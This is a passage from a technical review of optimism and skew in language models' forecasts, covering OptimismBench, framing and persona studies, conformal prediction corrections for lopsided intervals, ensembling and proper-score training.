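The long-range correlation in FreeCiv was −0.42 in the May paper and positive in the November paper. Both papers based it on the CRPS, so counting misses by side doesn't explain the difference, which must come from the test itself.

The replays are an unlikely cause. Lee and colleagues subtract the score that a perfect forecast would get, which is the same for every model on a given question, so subtracting it can't change how the models rank. Using one outcome per question adds noise, but noise would normally weaken a correlation, not reverse it.

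The difference in horizon can't be the whole explanation. The May forecasts went up to 210 turns ahead and the November ones only to 150, but the May correlation was already −0.36 at 150 turns.

New models don't seem to explain the reversed sign either. Nine models appear in both papers, from DeepSeek V3 to GPT-5. Their published November scores have a rank correlation of +0.53 with ECI, close to the result for all 24 models, though nine are too few for a firm conclusion.

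The number of questions in each prompt also has little effect on the correlation with capability. Lee and colleagues mainly asked for 13 to 20 numerical forecasts at a time. When they asked for one at a time, the scores changed but the correlation was almost identical, at +0.61.

The mix of questions is the best-supported explanation. Of the 300 numerical questions in November, 240 are about running totals, such as technologies known or cities captured by a certain turn. These can grow quickly but don't collapse. Only 45 questions are about territory, population or number of cities, and none are about treasuries, which had the strongest negative correlation in May. Technologies, one of the two quantities with a positive correlation in May, feature heavily in November. Questions about technologies and wonders account for 58% of the total score before Lee and colleagues subtract the score of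 a perfect forecast.

A simulated epidemic in the November paper supports the same conclusion. Lee and colleagues asked models how many people in a region of 5,000 would catch a disease between day 20 and day 40 or 60, and more capable models did better, with a correlation of +0.75. Unlike the daily counts in the May paper, a total of new infections can't fall. However, the models also had information about the population and how the disease spread, which could explain the result as much as the type of question does.

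The direct test would be to calculate the November correlation for only the 45 questions about territory, population and cities. Lee and colleagues have released their questions, outcomes and model answers, so anyone could do this, but 45 questions from eight games might be too few for a clear answer. If the correlation is still clearly positive, the explanation must be something less obvious, such as the particular games or how each paper scaled its scores. There is currently no evidence for or against either.

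## Good outcomes, bad outcomes and the wording of the prompt

The leans in the simulated games and epidemics don't show whether language models favour good outcomes. OptimismBench, which Cho and Koshiyama released in July 2026, tests this by keeping the situation the same and changing which outcome the question names.

### Two questions about one event

OptimismBench has 60 invented scenarios, ten each on academic life, business, everyday tasks, health habits, public policy and work projects. In one, a student has attended most classes before an exam but still finds some topics unfamiliar. The model estimates the probability that the student passes and, separately, the probability that the student does not pass. A consistent pair of answers adds up to 100. The score is

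Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)) = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

Cho and Koshiyama call a model with a positive average optimistic and one with a negative average pessimistic.

The abstract introduces the idea with the example of a model that gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. It describes the missing 15 points as a distortion but doesn't mention the direction. The formula gives 70 + 15 − 100 = −15, which counts as pessimistic, although a 70% chance of success sounds favorable for the startup. A model that gave success 15% and failure 70% would also score −15, because swapping the two answers doesn't change their sum.

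The formula also misses the most ordinary kind of optimism. Suppose the startup has a 50% chance of success, and a model puts success at 70% and failure at 30%. The model is 20 points too optimistic, but its answers add up to 100% and its Skew is zero.

### Results for 16 models

Fourteen of the 16 models had a positive average Skew, from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. GPT-5.4 scored +10.0. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had negative averages, at −5.1 and −7.7. The margin of error is about 2 to 3 points, so none of these averages is likely to be due to chance. When a scenario stated the probability outright, such as a 25% acceptance rate, the models' answers were consistent.

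Differences between models accounted for 35.3% of the variation in Skew, differences between scenarios for 24.2%, and the topic for only 3.7%. (A second calculation in the appendix gives 38.6% for the model and 1.4% for the topic.) The topic's share includes only shifts that are the same for every model, so a small share doesn't mean that topic hardly matters. On health scenarios, GPT-5.4-mini had its highest average, +19.9, and Sonnet 4.6 had one of its lowest, −10.2. Opposite movements like these largely cancel out in the topic's share. The scenarios contain no prices, case counts or other quantities, so they can't show whether numerical forecasts lean differently by topic.

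The prompt's language made little difference on average. A model's Skew had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across six languages, compared with 7.2 points between models.

### What a sum above 100 means

For six models, Cho and Koshiyama report the success and failure answers separately, from a pilot with five runs per question. The last column of this table averages the stated chance of success with the chance of success implied by the failure answer, which cancels out any tendency to raise or lower both answers.

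| Model | Average P(success) | Average P(failure) | Skew | Balanced chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 | 49.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 | 46.7% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 | 51.3% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 | 46.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 | 47.3% |

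Sonnet 4.6 has the most negative Skew of all 16 models, but its balanced chance of success is slightly higher than those of Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1, which both count as optimistic. The six Skews span 21 points, while the balanced chances span only five.

The balanced chance doesn't measure optimism either, because nobody knows how often these invented students and startups would succeed. Cho and Koshiyama compare each answer with 50% and conclude that Sonnet 4.6 underestimates opportunities, which would follow only if half of the scenarios ended in success. They do acknowledge that GPT-5.4-mini's score comes from inflating both answers, and that Skew measures internal consistency.

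People don't usually show this kind of inconsistency with pairs. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), a study of human probability judgments, notes that people's estimates for two complementary events add up to 100% on average, but their estimates for a larger set of separate events tend to add up to more than they should. It attributes both patterns to random noise in memory. Noise pulls estimates toward 50%, which raises the smaller estimate in a pair by as much as it lowers the larger one. This kind of noise therefore wouldn't explain the models' Skews. However, nobody has given people the OptimismBench scenarios, so the comparison is indirect.

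Language models also give probabilities that don't add up to 100% when success and failure aren't involved. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), a model called Jev gave separate probabilities for three labels, exactly one of which applied. They added up to 114% on average, while another model's added up to 71%. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* applies the same formula as OptimismBench to the numbers that models assign to pairs of words such as "likely" and "unlikely". The sums were below 100 on average, which the study treats as the two words failing to complement each other, without mentioning pessimism.

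A tendency to agree with the question could also produce a positive Skew. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) finds that some models are strongly biased toward "yes" and others toward "no". Cho and Koshiyama write that their paired questions separate optimism from agreement, but a model that tends to agree would give higher answers to both. The differences they found between models are real, but seem mainly to reflect how readily each model overstates whatever outcome the question names.

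### Post-training as a cause

Cho and Koshiyama also compared 11 models from before post-training (base models) with the chat versions that companies made from them.

| Family | Pairs | Skew of base models | Skew of chat models | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 5 | −12.4 to +16.1 | −21.4 to +9.0 | −5.6 to −16.2 |
| Llama | 4 | −33.7 to +1.9 | +7.3 to +21.9 | +15.2 to +40.9 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 1 | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
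| Mistral-Small-24B | 1 | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

Both models in a pair have the same architecture and initial training, so post-training is the most likely cause of the change. Most of the shifts are too large to be noise. The evidence that each family shifts in its own direction is weaker, because models in one family share much of their post-training and so aren't independent cases. Some base models also often failed to give a usable answer. Two of the Llama base models gave one only about 60% of the time, and the Mistral base model only 11%.

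Post-training made Qwen3-14B's answers almost perfectly consistent, moving it from +16.1 to −0.1, but moved Qwen3-1.7B further from consistency, from −12.4 to −21.4. The changes therefore aren't simply toward or away from optimism. Cho and Koshiyama hypothesize that Qwen's training rewarded truthfulness more and Llama's rewarded helpfulness more, but they didn't test this.

These shifts may have nothing to do with the damage that post-training did to Llama-3.1's epidemic forecasts, since that experiment didn't ask for probabilities.

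### Context, warnings and advice

Adding one sentence to the prompt changed the probabilities by more than most of the differences between models. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet, a favourable sentence raised the estimate by 13 to 15 points and an unfavourable one lowered it by 7 to 10. But these sentences contained evidence, such as whether a startup's founder had ten years of industry experience. A good forecaster would change the estimate too, so the experiment doesn't show that a hopeful tone has any effect.

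A cleaner test changed only the person in the scenario, from "a person" to "you" or "a close friend". The estimates moved by less than two points in both models tested.

Cho and Koshiyama also warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to be too optimistic and asked it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0, and they conclude that the warning removed only about a third of its Skew of +10.0. That comparison may understate the effect, because Skew adds the success and failure answers together. If each fell by 3.6 points, Skew would fall by 7.2. A fall in both would also mean that the model was giving lower probabilities in general, which isn't what they had asked it to do.

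In a pilot with seven models and ten scenarios, the sign of most models' scores depended on what they rated. Six of the seven had negative scores, from −13 to −69, when they rated how strongly they would recommend an action and how strongly they would recommend the alternative. All seven had positive scores, from +16 to +42, when they rated the significance of opportunities and risks.

Cho and Koshiyama interpret this as caution in one task and optimism in the other, but the ratings don't have to add up to 100. A business plan can have a very important opportunity and a very important risk, so rating each at 70 is reasonable, though it would score +40. Similarly, a model that gives lukewarm ratings to both approving a bike lane and postponing the decision isn't necessarily cautious about bike lanes.

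Framing studies have similar limits as evidence about forecasts. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), models chose a safe option over a gamble more often when the safe option was described in terms of lives saved rather than lives lost. Extra information didn't remove the effect in most of the models. But a model could choose differently under the two wordings while forecasting the same number of deaths.

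### Signed errors on real questions

Questions with known outcomes can show whether forecast probabilities are too high. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus that resolved between 2019 and 2025. The signed error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". It averaged +0.118 for GPT-4o, +0.071 for Claude and +0.140 for Gemini.

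All three models therefore overestimated how often the answer would be "yes", but this isn't the same as optimism, because "yes" can be good news (a vaccine will be ready) or bad news (a company will go bankrupt). Spiro didn't label which questions were which. The result fits the idea that models overestimate the probability of whatever event a question names. The positive Skew of most models in OptimismBench fits it too, but the two studies tested different models.

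Caution could produce the same error, because forecasts near 50% are too high on average when most questions resolve "no". Checking the reversed questions, such as whether the company will avoid bankruptcy, would separate the two explanations. A cautious model's forecasts would be too low on average for these questions, while those of a model that overstates the probability of whatever event is named would still be too high.

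Leaked answers probably make the errors look smaller. Spiro flagged 27.1% of the questions because all three models answered them correctly with extreme confidence, so their errors were close to zero. Leaving these questions out would raise GPT-4o's average error to about +0.16. However, some of them may have been easy rather than leaked, and leaving those out would exaggerate the error.

The errors also varied by topic, from +0.074 for geopolitics to +0.249 for technology, averaged over the three models. The comparison included only 24 technology questions, so the gap could be chance. Human forecasters on Metaculus had almost the same error, +0.250, on the technology questions that resolved before ChatGPT's release. Spiro suggests that the models inherited human biases from their training data. Unexpected outcomes on a few questions could also have made both people and models look too confident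 of "yes".

### From probabilities to intervals

An evaluator can build an interval by asking a model for the probability that a quantity will be above various thresholds. If the model overstates the probability of whatever event a question names, the interval depends on whether the questions use "above" or "below".

Suppose the model's underlying forecast is a correct normal distribution with median T. When asked separately, the model gives a 55% chance that the outcome will be above T and a 55% chance that it will be below T, so the Skew is +10. These answers imply medians 0.126 standard deviations above and below T, respectively. The gap between them is about 0.25 standard deviations, or roughly 8% of the width of a 90% interval.

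This table shows the resulting intervals if the same shift applies at every threshold.

| Questions used for the bounds | Bounds, in standard deviations from T | Outcomes below | Outcomes above |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Above" for both | −1.52 to +1.77 | 6.4% | 3.8% |
| "Below" for both | −1.77 to +1.52 | 3.8% | 6.4% |
| "Below" for the lower, "above" for the upper | −1.77 to +1.77 | 3.8% | 3.8% |

When all the questions are "above" questions, the interval leans high whether high values are good or bad. When a "below" question sets the lower bound and an "above" question sets the upper bound, the interval is too wide but doesn't lean either way.

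If high values are good, a genuinely optimistic model might instead give "above T" 55% and "below T" 45%. Both answers would imply the same median, 0.126 standard deviations too high. The whole interval would shift toward good outcomes, but the model's Skew would be zero.

The tails are harder to predict. If the model adds five percentage points to every probability instead of shifting every threshold equally, it will never give "above T" less than a 5% chance, so the "above" questions will never produce a finite 95th percentile. Cho and Koshiyama wrote their scenarios so that reasonable answers would lie between 20% and 80%, so their results are weak evidence about the tails.

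All of this assumes that the tilt in separate probability questions carries over to intervals. Cho and Koshiyama write that its effect on forecasts "has not been directly measured", and no later study seems to have measured it. The effect may be smaller when a model gives all its percentiles in one answer, because it can keep each number consistent with the earlier ones.

### Wording and numeric forecasts

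In *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?*, Ren and Wang (2025) provide the most direct evidence that a prompt's wording can shift a model's numbers toward good or bad outcomes. They gave a model the forecasts of experts in a European Central Bank survey and asked it to combine them. Depending on the version, the prompt began by telling the model that it had a more positive outlook on the future market, a neutral one or a negative one.

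The positive outlook raised forecasts of GDP growth, especially around turning points, and lowered forecasts of unemployment. The negative outlook raised forecasts of inflation. The forecasts therefore moved toward news that matched the outlook, whether that meant a higher or lower number. Ren and Wang show the differences in charts without giving their average size, and they asked only for point forecasts. The prompt told the model what outlook to have, so the shift may show only that the model followed the instruction.

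Assigning a professional background had almost no effect in a much larger test. In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) had GPT-4o answer 50 rounds of the same survey as each of 2,368 economic experts. The average error with personas differed by 0.01 percentage points from the average error without them (p = 0.31). The forecasts also varied little between personas. For inflation in the following year, their typical standard deviation was 0.04 points, compared with 0.24 for the human experts.

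This doesn't rule out an effect of hopeful or worried personas, because Iadisernia and Camassa removed any persona description that expressed optimism, scepticism or another opinion. They also gave every persona the latest economic data and the central bank's press release, which may have affected the forecasts much more than a list of research interests.

A persona can change a forecast when its background bears directly on the question. In *Who Saw It Coming?*, Claude Opus 4 and a ChatGPT model received the same data on US inflation in 2021. They forecast inflation of about 4% to 6% when told to answer as an economist who remembered the 1970s, and 2% to 3% when told to answer as one whose career began in the mid-2000s. Actual inflation averaged 6.9%, so the gloomier persona's forecasts were closer.

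The study assumes that any memory of what followed affects all personas equally and therefore cancels out when one forecast is subtracted from the other. That assumption is doubtful here because many articles compared the inflation of 2021 with that of the 1970s, so mentioning the 1970s could help a model recall the outcome.

In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, GPT-5.4 was slightly less optimistic about the US economy than real executives were. The model played the chief financial officer of a specific company on a specific date and rated its optimism from 0 to 100. Across 6,075 survey responses, the model's mean was 56.6 and the executives' was 60.1. The medians were closer, at 59.3 and 60.0.

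The model was meant to predict each executive's answers, so the gap doesn't show whether either group was right about the economy. In almost two-thirds of cases, the prompt also included the executive's earlier ratings, with an instruction to rely heavily on them. For executives with no earlier ratings, the model's answers within the same quarter varied only about 25% as much as the real ones. Like the survey experiment with GPT-4o, this suggests that a job description alone has little effect on a model's answers.

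General advice on how to forecast doesn't move the average much either. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tried 38 prompts on 100 yes-or-no questions with four older models. The average forecast ranged from 42.7% to 47.9%, compared with 45.3% for the plain prompt. The largest shift, 2.6 points, would move the median of a normal distribution by less than 0.07 standard deviations if it applied near the median. Forecasts averaged 46.1% with an emotional appeal and 45.1% with a prompt about high personal stakes. However, an average over mixed questions could hide opposite shifts on good and bad news.

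Requests for a "best case" and a "worst case" are riskier because they label one bound good and the other bad. Like "realistic", they also don't specify probabilities. Suppose high values are good in the earlier lognormal example, and a model with the correct distribution uses the 95th percentile for "best case" and the 1st for "worst case". Its interval would run from 31 to 228, with 5% of outcomes above it and 1% below. If high values were bad, the interval would run from 44 to 320, with 5% below and 1% above. In both cases, outcomes better than the "best case" would be five times as common as outcomes worse than the "worst case", so the model would look pessimistic.

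### A test with mirrored quantities

A better test would ask for the same percentiles in every version and change only the quantity or the tone. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) includes a framing test that is a useful template. It describes a result either as a percentage or as the remaining percentage of the opposite measure, and asks the model to evaluate it. A forecasting version would instead ask the model to predict both percentages.

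The employed and unemployed shares of the labour force, from the earlier example, are a convenient pair. The 5th percentile for one must equal 100 minus the 95th percentile for the other. An evaluator would ask for each share with a neutral, a hopeful and a worried introduction, in six separate conversations. The introductions should contain no evidence about the economy:

- **Neutral:** "I am writing a note about the job market."
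- **Hopeful:** "I am hoping for good news about the job market."
- **Worried:** "I am worried about bad news in the job market."

Everything else should stay the same, including the background text, the description of the series and the order of the percentiles. It's best to turn off web search, because a worried tone in the prompt might lead the model to search for worrying articles. Ren and Wang's instruction to have a negative outlook could be added as a check. If even that has no effect, the test may not be sensitive enough to detect the effect of a change in tone.

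The table shows invented results for one question.

| Introduction | Median, unemployed | Median, employed | Sum minus 100 | Balanced unemployment forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful | 4.9% | 95.3% | +0.2 | 4.8% |
| Neutral | 5.1% | 95.1% | +0.2 | 5.0% |
| Worried | 5.4% | 94.8% | +0.2 | 5.3% |

The sum of the employment and unemployment medians is always 0.2 points too high, so the model raises whichever share the question names by about 0.1 points. This is the numeric equivalent of a positive Skew and is unrelated to good or bad news. Averaging the unemployment median with 100 minus the employment median removes this effect and gives the balanced forecast. The balanced forecast is 0.5 points higher in the worried version than in the hopeful one, so the tone has shifted it toward bad news.

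The same calculation works for the bounds if the lower bound for one share is paired with the upper bound for the other. Suppose the neutral introduction produces intervals of 4% to 7% for unemployment and 93% to 96% for employment, and the worried one produces 4% to 8% and 92% to 96%. The worried introduction has then widened both intervals toward the worse outcome, even if the medians haven't moved. A test that used only point forecasts would not detect this.

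Ordinary logarithms would distort the comparison, because a rise in unemployment from 5% to 7% is a large change on the log scale but the matching fall in employment from 95% to 93% is a small one. Percentage points avoid this problem, as do log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), because replacing p with 1 − p changes only their sign.

The test needs other pairs, such as the shares of flights that arrive on time and late, or of patients who survive and die. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) varies its wording at four probability levels, from 20% to 80%, and forecasts of shares should cover a similar range in case the effect depends on the level. A pair in which neither quantity is clearly good or bad is a good control. For example, dollars per euro and euros per dollar are reciprocals, so their logarithms differ only in sign. A model could still tend to raise whichever quantity the prompt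 names, but good or bad news shouldn't affect its forecasts.

The analysis should use questions, not answers, as its units. For each question, the evaluator averages the repeated runs, subtracts the hopeful balanced forecast from the worried one, and reverses the sign if higher values are good. Dividing by the width of the neutral interval makes these differences comparable across questions for one model. The average difference is the effect of tone, and its standard error is calculated from the variation across questions. Closely related questions should still count as a group, because the wording may affect a model's forecasts in the same way on all of them.

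This comparison needs far fewer questions than a test that relies on outcomes. Suppose the worried wording shifts the median by an average of 0.1 standard deviations of the forecast, and the shift has a standard deviation of 0.3 across questions, in the same units. About 70 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Detecting a lean of the same size by counting outcomes above and below the median would take about 1,200 questions. An economic shock also can't create a false effect of tone, because the comparison doesn't use outcomes.

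Testing whether the neutral forecasts are too optimistic still requires comparing them with outcomes. If outcomes are worse than the neutral forecasts across many unrelated questions, the model is too optimistic, even if its answers for mirrored quantities are perfectly consistent.

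## How to correct a lean

Once outcomes show that a model leans, an evaluator can adjust its predictions before anyone uses them. The right adjustment depends on the fault, which the evaluator can usually identify by looking at the medians together with the outcomes that fell outside the intervals.

| Pattern in past outcomes | Likely fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Far more than half on one side of the median, with most misses on that side | The whole forecast is too high or too low | Move the median and both bounds together |
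| Half on each side of the median, too many misses at both ends | The interval is too narrow | Widen both sides |
| Half on each side of the median, too many misses at one end | One bound is in the wrong place | Move that bound |

Shifting the whole forecast requires the fewest past questions, because every outcome helps estimate the shift. If a model's forecasts typically exceed outcomes by a factor of 1.3, the evaluator divides all three numbers by 1.3. Correcting a single bound requires far more questions, because its correct position depends on a few extreme outcomes.

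### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction uses a model's errors on past questions to set how far its bounds should move on new ones. It makes no assumption about how the model works or what shape the distribution has. With 99 past questions and a 90% target, the usual version has four steps:

1. For each past question, measure how far the outcome was outside the interval. If it was inside, record the distance to the nearer bound as a negative number.
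2. Sort the 99 results from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 90th smallest. (With n past questions, the position is the target multiplied by n + 1, rounded up.)
4. Move both bounds of each new interval outward by that amount.

This works because the error on a new question is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest past error. Marques and Graziadei give a short proof, which assumes only that the questions are exchangeable, meaning that the new question could just as well have been any of the old ones.

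Suppose a model has forecast the yearly percentage change in 99 commodity prices. Twenty outcomes were above their intervals, by 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20 percentage points. Only two were below, by 1 and 2 points. Of the outcomes inside their intervals, the three closest to the lower bound were above it by 1, 2 and 3 points.

The 90th smallest error, which is also the tenth largest, is 11 points. Moving both bounds outward by 11 points restores coverage, but it pushes the lower bound, which was already too low, down further, and all the remaining misses are above the interval.

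### Separate adjustments for each bound

The two-tailed version ranks the errors of each bound separately. For a 90% interval, each bound should have 5% of outcomes beyond it, so with 99 past questions each bound moves by the fifth largest of its own errors. In the example, the upper bound moves outward by 16 points. The five largest errors for the lower bound are 2, 1, −1, −2 and −3, so it moves by −3 points, which is 3 points inward.

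| Intervals | Outcomes below | Outcomes inside | Outcomes above | Coverage | Example interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 77 | 20 | 78% | −10% to +20% |
| Symmetric correction | 0 | 90 | 9 | 91% | −21% to +31% |
| Two-tailed correction | 4 | 91 | 4 | 92% | −7% to +36% |

The two-tailed intervals have balanced misses and are 9 points narrower than the symmetric ones. The miss counts come from the same 99 questions used to set the adjustments. On new questions, about 5% of outcomes should fall beyond each two-tailed bound. The median needs its own correction, which is the 50th smallest value of the outcome minus the median forecast.

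Allain, Da Veiga and Staber (2026), in *Asymmetric conformal prediction with penalized kernel sum-of-squares*, credit the two-tailed version to a 2014 paper by Linusson and colleagues. They note that the two-tailed version guarantees coverage on each side, whereas the symmetric version guarantees only total coverage. The extra guarantee can make intervals wider.

Whether two-tailed intervals, which adjust each end separately, are shorter than symmetric ones depends largely on how biased the forecasts are. In *Bias-Aware Conformal Prediction for Metric-Based Imaging Pipelines*, Cheung, Netherton and colleagues (2024) proved that a constant bias can lengthen symmetric intervals by up to twice its size but doesn't change the length of two-tailed ones. They tested this on measurements from medical scans. Estimates of right lung volume had an average bias of 87 cm³, and the symmetric intervals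 averaged 304 cm³, compared with 200 cm³ for the two-tailed ones. Estimates of heart volume had almost no bias, and the two-tailed intervals were longer, averaging 450 cm³ compared with 303 cm³.

The small sample probably contributed to the heart result. Each correction used 35 patients, and with that few, the two-tailed rule moves each bound by its single largest error.

### Corrections of language models' intervals

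Epstein and colleagues applied conformal prediction to the intervals in FermiEval, their set of order-of-magnitude questions. The corrected 99% intervals had accurate coverage, and the abstract reports that the interval score fell by 54%. That figure matches the result for GPT-4o-mini alone, whose score fell from 237.6 to 109.0. Across the three models in the main comparison, the average score fell by 59% for 99% intervals, 28% for 95% intervals and 25% for 90% intervals.

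The method calculates a single adjustment and moves both bounds outward by that amount. Because the answers are powers of ten, an adjustment of 1 divides the lower bound by ten and multiplies the upper bound by ten. If the original intervals leaned, the corrected ones could still have nearly all their misses on one side. Epstein and colleagues don't report how many misses fall on each side.

Hobor and colleagues also used a symmetric correction, but scaled it to each interval's width. They divided each past error by the width of the model's interval, found the multiple needed for the target coverage, and built a new interval extending that many widths on each side of the point estimate. This brought coverage for most groups close to 95%. The multiples were typically between 2 and 5, which the paper describes as widening the intervals by 2 to 5 times. But its formula applies the multiple on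 each side, so the new intervals would be 4 to 10 times as wide as the originals.

This correction discards any asymmetry in the model's own interval and doesn't move the centre. That is a serious weakness for the US health questions, where the models' answers were typically far too low. For example, a symmetric interval around 18% that reaches 40% must also extend below zero.

Hobor and colleagues had too few questions for a two-tailed correction. They set aside 30 of the 100 questions in each dataset, but a two-tailed 95% interval needs at least 39 past questions. The symmetric version needs at least 19, which is more than the minimum of 15 they recommend.

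### Adjustments that vary by question

A two-tailed correction moves every upper bound by the same amount, but a model might lean high on some questions and low on others. Two methods from 2026 learn how lopsided each interval should be.

Marques and Graziadei train three statistical models in sequence. One predicts the outcome, another predicts the typical size of the error, and a third predicts the tilt, γ. The interval is

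[centre − r × size × e^(−γ), centre + r × size × e^γ]

where the usual conformal step sets r. If γ is 0.3, the upper bound is about 1.8 times as far from the centre as the lower one. To train the tilt model, Marques and Graziadei divide each past signed error by its predicted size and apply the inverse hyperbolic sine to half the result. This keeps the sign but reduces the influence of very large errors. On seven datasets, including house prices and bicycle rentals, the 90% intervals were 3% to 18% narrower on average than intervals without the tilt.

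Allain and colleagues also learn the two sides separately, but add a penalty when they differ. A large penalty makes the intervals symmetric, and the method sets the penalty's size from the data. It defaults to symmetric intervals unless asymmetric ones are clearly better. In a test where the true noise was symmetric, the method produced fully asymmetric intervals less often with 200 data points than with 100. Some of the asymmetry in small samples is therefore chance, so there is good reason for caution in correcting an apparent lean based on a few dozen questions.

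Both methods guarantee total coverage but not coverage on each side, because their last step applies the same adjustment to both sides. Neither paper tests language models. An evaluator could try the same approach with features known at the time of the forecast, such as the topic, the recent trend and whether a higher value is good news. This would probably take hundreds of resolved questions.

### Averaging several models

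Averaging cancels leans only when they point in opposite directions. Suppose one model's forecasts for the earlier lognormal quantity are too high by a factor of 1.3 and another's are too low by the same factor. Averaging the logarithms of their forecasts gives the correct median and bounds. But the evaluator needs past outcomes to know that the leans are opposite, and could use the same outcomes to correct each model directly.

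Available evidence suggests that models often lean the same way. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers to 529 estimation questions from 15 open models. In the main data, every model's average error was positive, and for ten of them it was clearly positive. Averaging all 15 didn't reduce the bias at all, though it would have reduced it by a factor of 3.87 if the models' biases had been independent.

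Asking one model repeatedly helps even less with a lean. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that if each answer is expected to be too high by some amount, the average of any number of answers is expected to be too high by the same amount. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's tests, averaging 30 answers from one model typically reduced its error by only 1.7%.

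A linear correction based on questions with known answers removed the overall bias, but not the errors on individual questions. The models also overestimated quantities below about two million and underestimated larger ones. Grouping questions by their true answers exaggerates this pattern, so any correction for it should use the size of the forecast instead.

Larger commercial models share errors too. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, recorded daily calls on 24 US-listed stocks from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. When all three made a call on the same stock in a calm market, their calls were unanimously "Buy" 97% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.96, so the three were equivalent to about 1.03 independent voters. Models that all issue "Buy" calls are necessarily right or wrong together, so averaging their calls wouldn't remove a shared optimism.

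Spiro found that three models' errors on yes-or-no forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among people. Averaging still helps by reducing noise. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that the average of several forecasts was far more accurate than a single forecast, but that averaging more than a handful added little.

### Historical ranges and prompt warnings

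When a quantity has a long record, an evaluator can start from its past changes instead of the model's bounds. For example, in the stock-return test by Chen and colleagues, an interval from GPT-4o's lower bound to the historical 90th percentile would have covered 80.3% of outcomes against a target of 80%, with misses split almost evenly above and below. However, this combination was chosen after seeing the results, so it would need testing on new data.

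GPT-4o had the historical returns in its prompt and still set its upper bound too low. Calculating the historical range separately therefore seems safer than relying on the model to reproduce it. No published study seems to have tested whether starting from a calculated range removes a lean in a language model's intervals.

Warning the model about its bias is easier but less reliable. Cho and Koshiyama's warning to GPT-5.4 had only a modest effect, and a stronger instruction can overcorrect. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested whether language models could judge the soundness of research proposals. Aggressive prompting generally reduced false approvals but increased false rejections. With this prompting, an instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 model correctly identified 89% of the weak proposals but only 17% of the strong ones.

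Asking for more numbers can also make things worse. In one experiment in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asking for a weight with each of several estimates widened the gap between answers to differently framed versions of the same question by 3.9 percentage points.

### Training on a proper score

Training can change the forecasts themselves. Rewarding each answer for a small squared error encourages a model to give nearly the same number every time, which removes the spread that an interval needs. In *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2026) instead used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) to score 12 answers as a group, and rewarded each answer for how much it improved the group's score.

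In one illustration, the outcome is 5 and the answers are 3, 4 and 8. Squared error ranks 8 last, but the group score gives 8 more credit than 3 because it is the only answer above the outcome. A small Qwen model trained with the group score had better-calibrated forecasts of computer code performance and molecular properties than models trained on single answers. Its point forecasts also improved.

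Other projects cover parts of the problem. *Quantile Regression with Large Language Models for Price Prediction* (2025) trains models to predict several quantiles with the pinball loss. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trains a model on real events after they resolve, but only to predict probabilities. No published study seems to have combined the two by training a language model on the interval score for future quantities.

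A proper score doesn't protect against a biased training set. *GPU Forecasters* (2026) trains a model to predict how much faster a program will run, using only programs that ran successfully. That is reasonable for predicting speed, but a model trained on company profits with bankrupt companies left out would learn to be too optimistic.

### How corrections fail

The most common problem is probably that past questions differ from future ones. An adjustment learned from one-month forecasts will usually be too small for one-year forecasts. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), which predicts the performance of AI models larger than those already trained, recommends choosing past cases that extend in the same direction as the new prediction. For one-year forecasts, that means using errors from earlier one-year forecasts.

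A correction can do harm when a trend breaks. When the finance executives missed in the calm years before 2008, the outcome was usually above their interval, so a two-tailed correction based on those years would have raised both bounds shortly before the crash. The danger is greater for capable language models, which, according to *Is Capability a Liability?*, already tend to set high upper bounds on fast-growing series. A cautious evaluator could wait to move any bound inward until the past questions include a downturn, but this would leave the intervals wider.

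Topics with few past questions are also difficult to correct. A two-tailed 90% correction needs at least 19 past questions, and with exactly 19 it moves each bound by that bound's largest error. Averaged over many sets of 19 questions, 5% of new outcomes would fall above the corrected upper bound, but for any one set the share could easily be anywhere from 0.3% to 15%. With 99 questions, the range is about 2% to 9%. Pooling several topics is usually better when each has fewer than about 100 questions.

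Pooling requires a suitable scale. An adjustment of 200,000 people would hardly matter for Tokyo but would put a small town's lower bound below zero. On a log scale, the adjustment becomes a percentage, which suits both. One percentage may still not be enough for the largest quantities, because Qin and Andriushchenko found lower coverage for larger ones. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Reduced-Order Surrogate Models Applied to Cloud Microphysics*, Katona, de Jong and Gunawardena (2025) used a two-tailed correction for cloud droplet quantities, which can't be negative. They acknowledge that a standard correction doesn't adapt an interval's width to how uncertain each case is.

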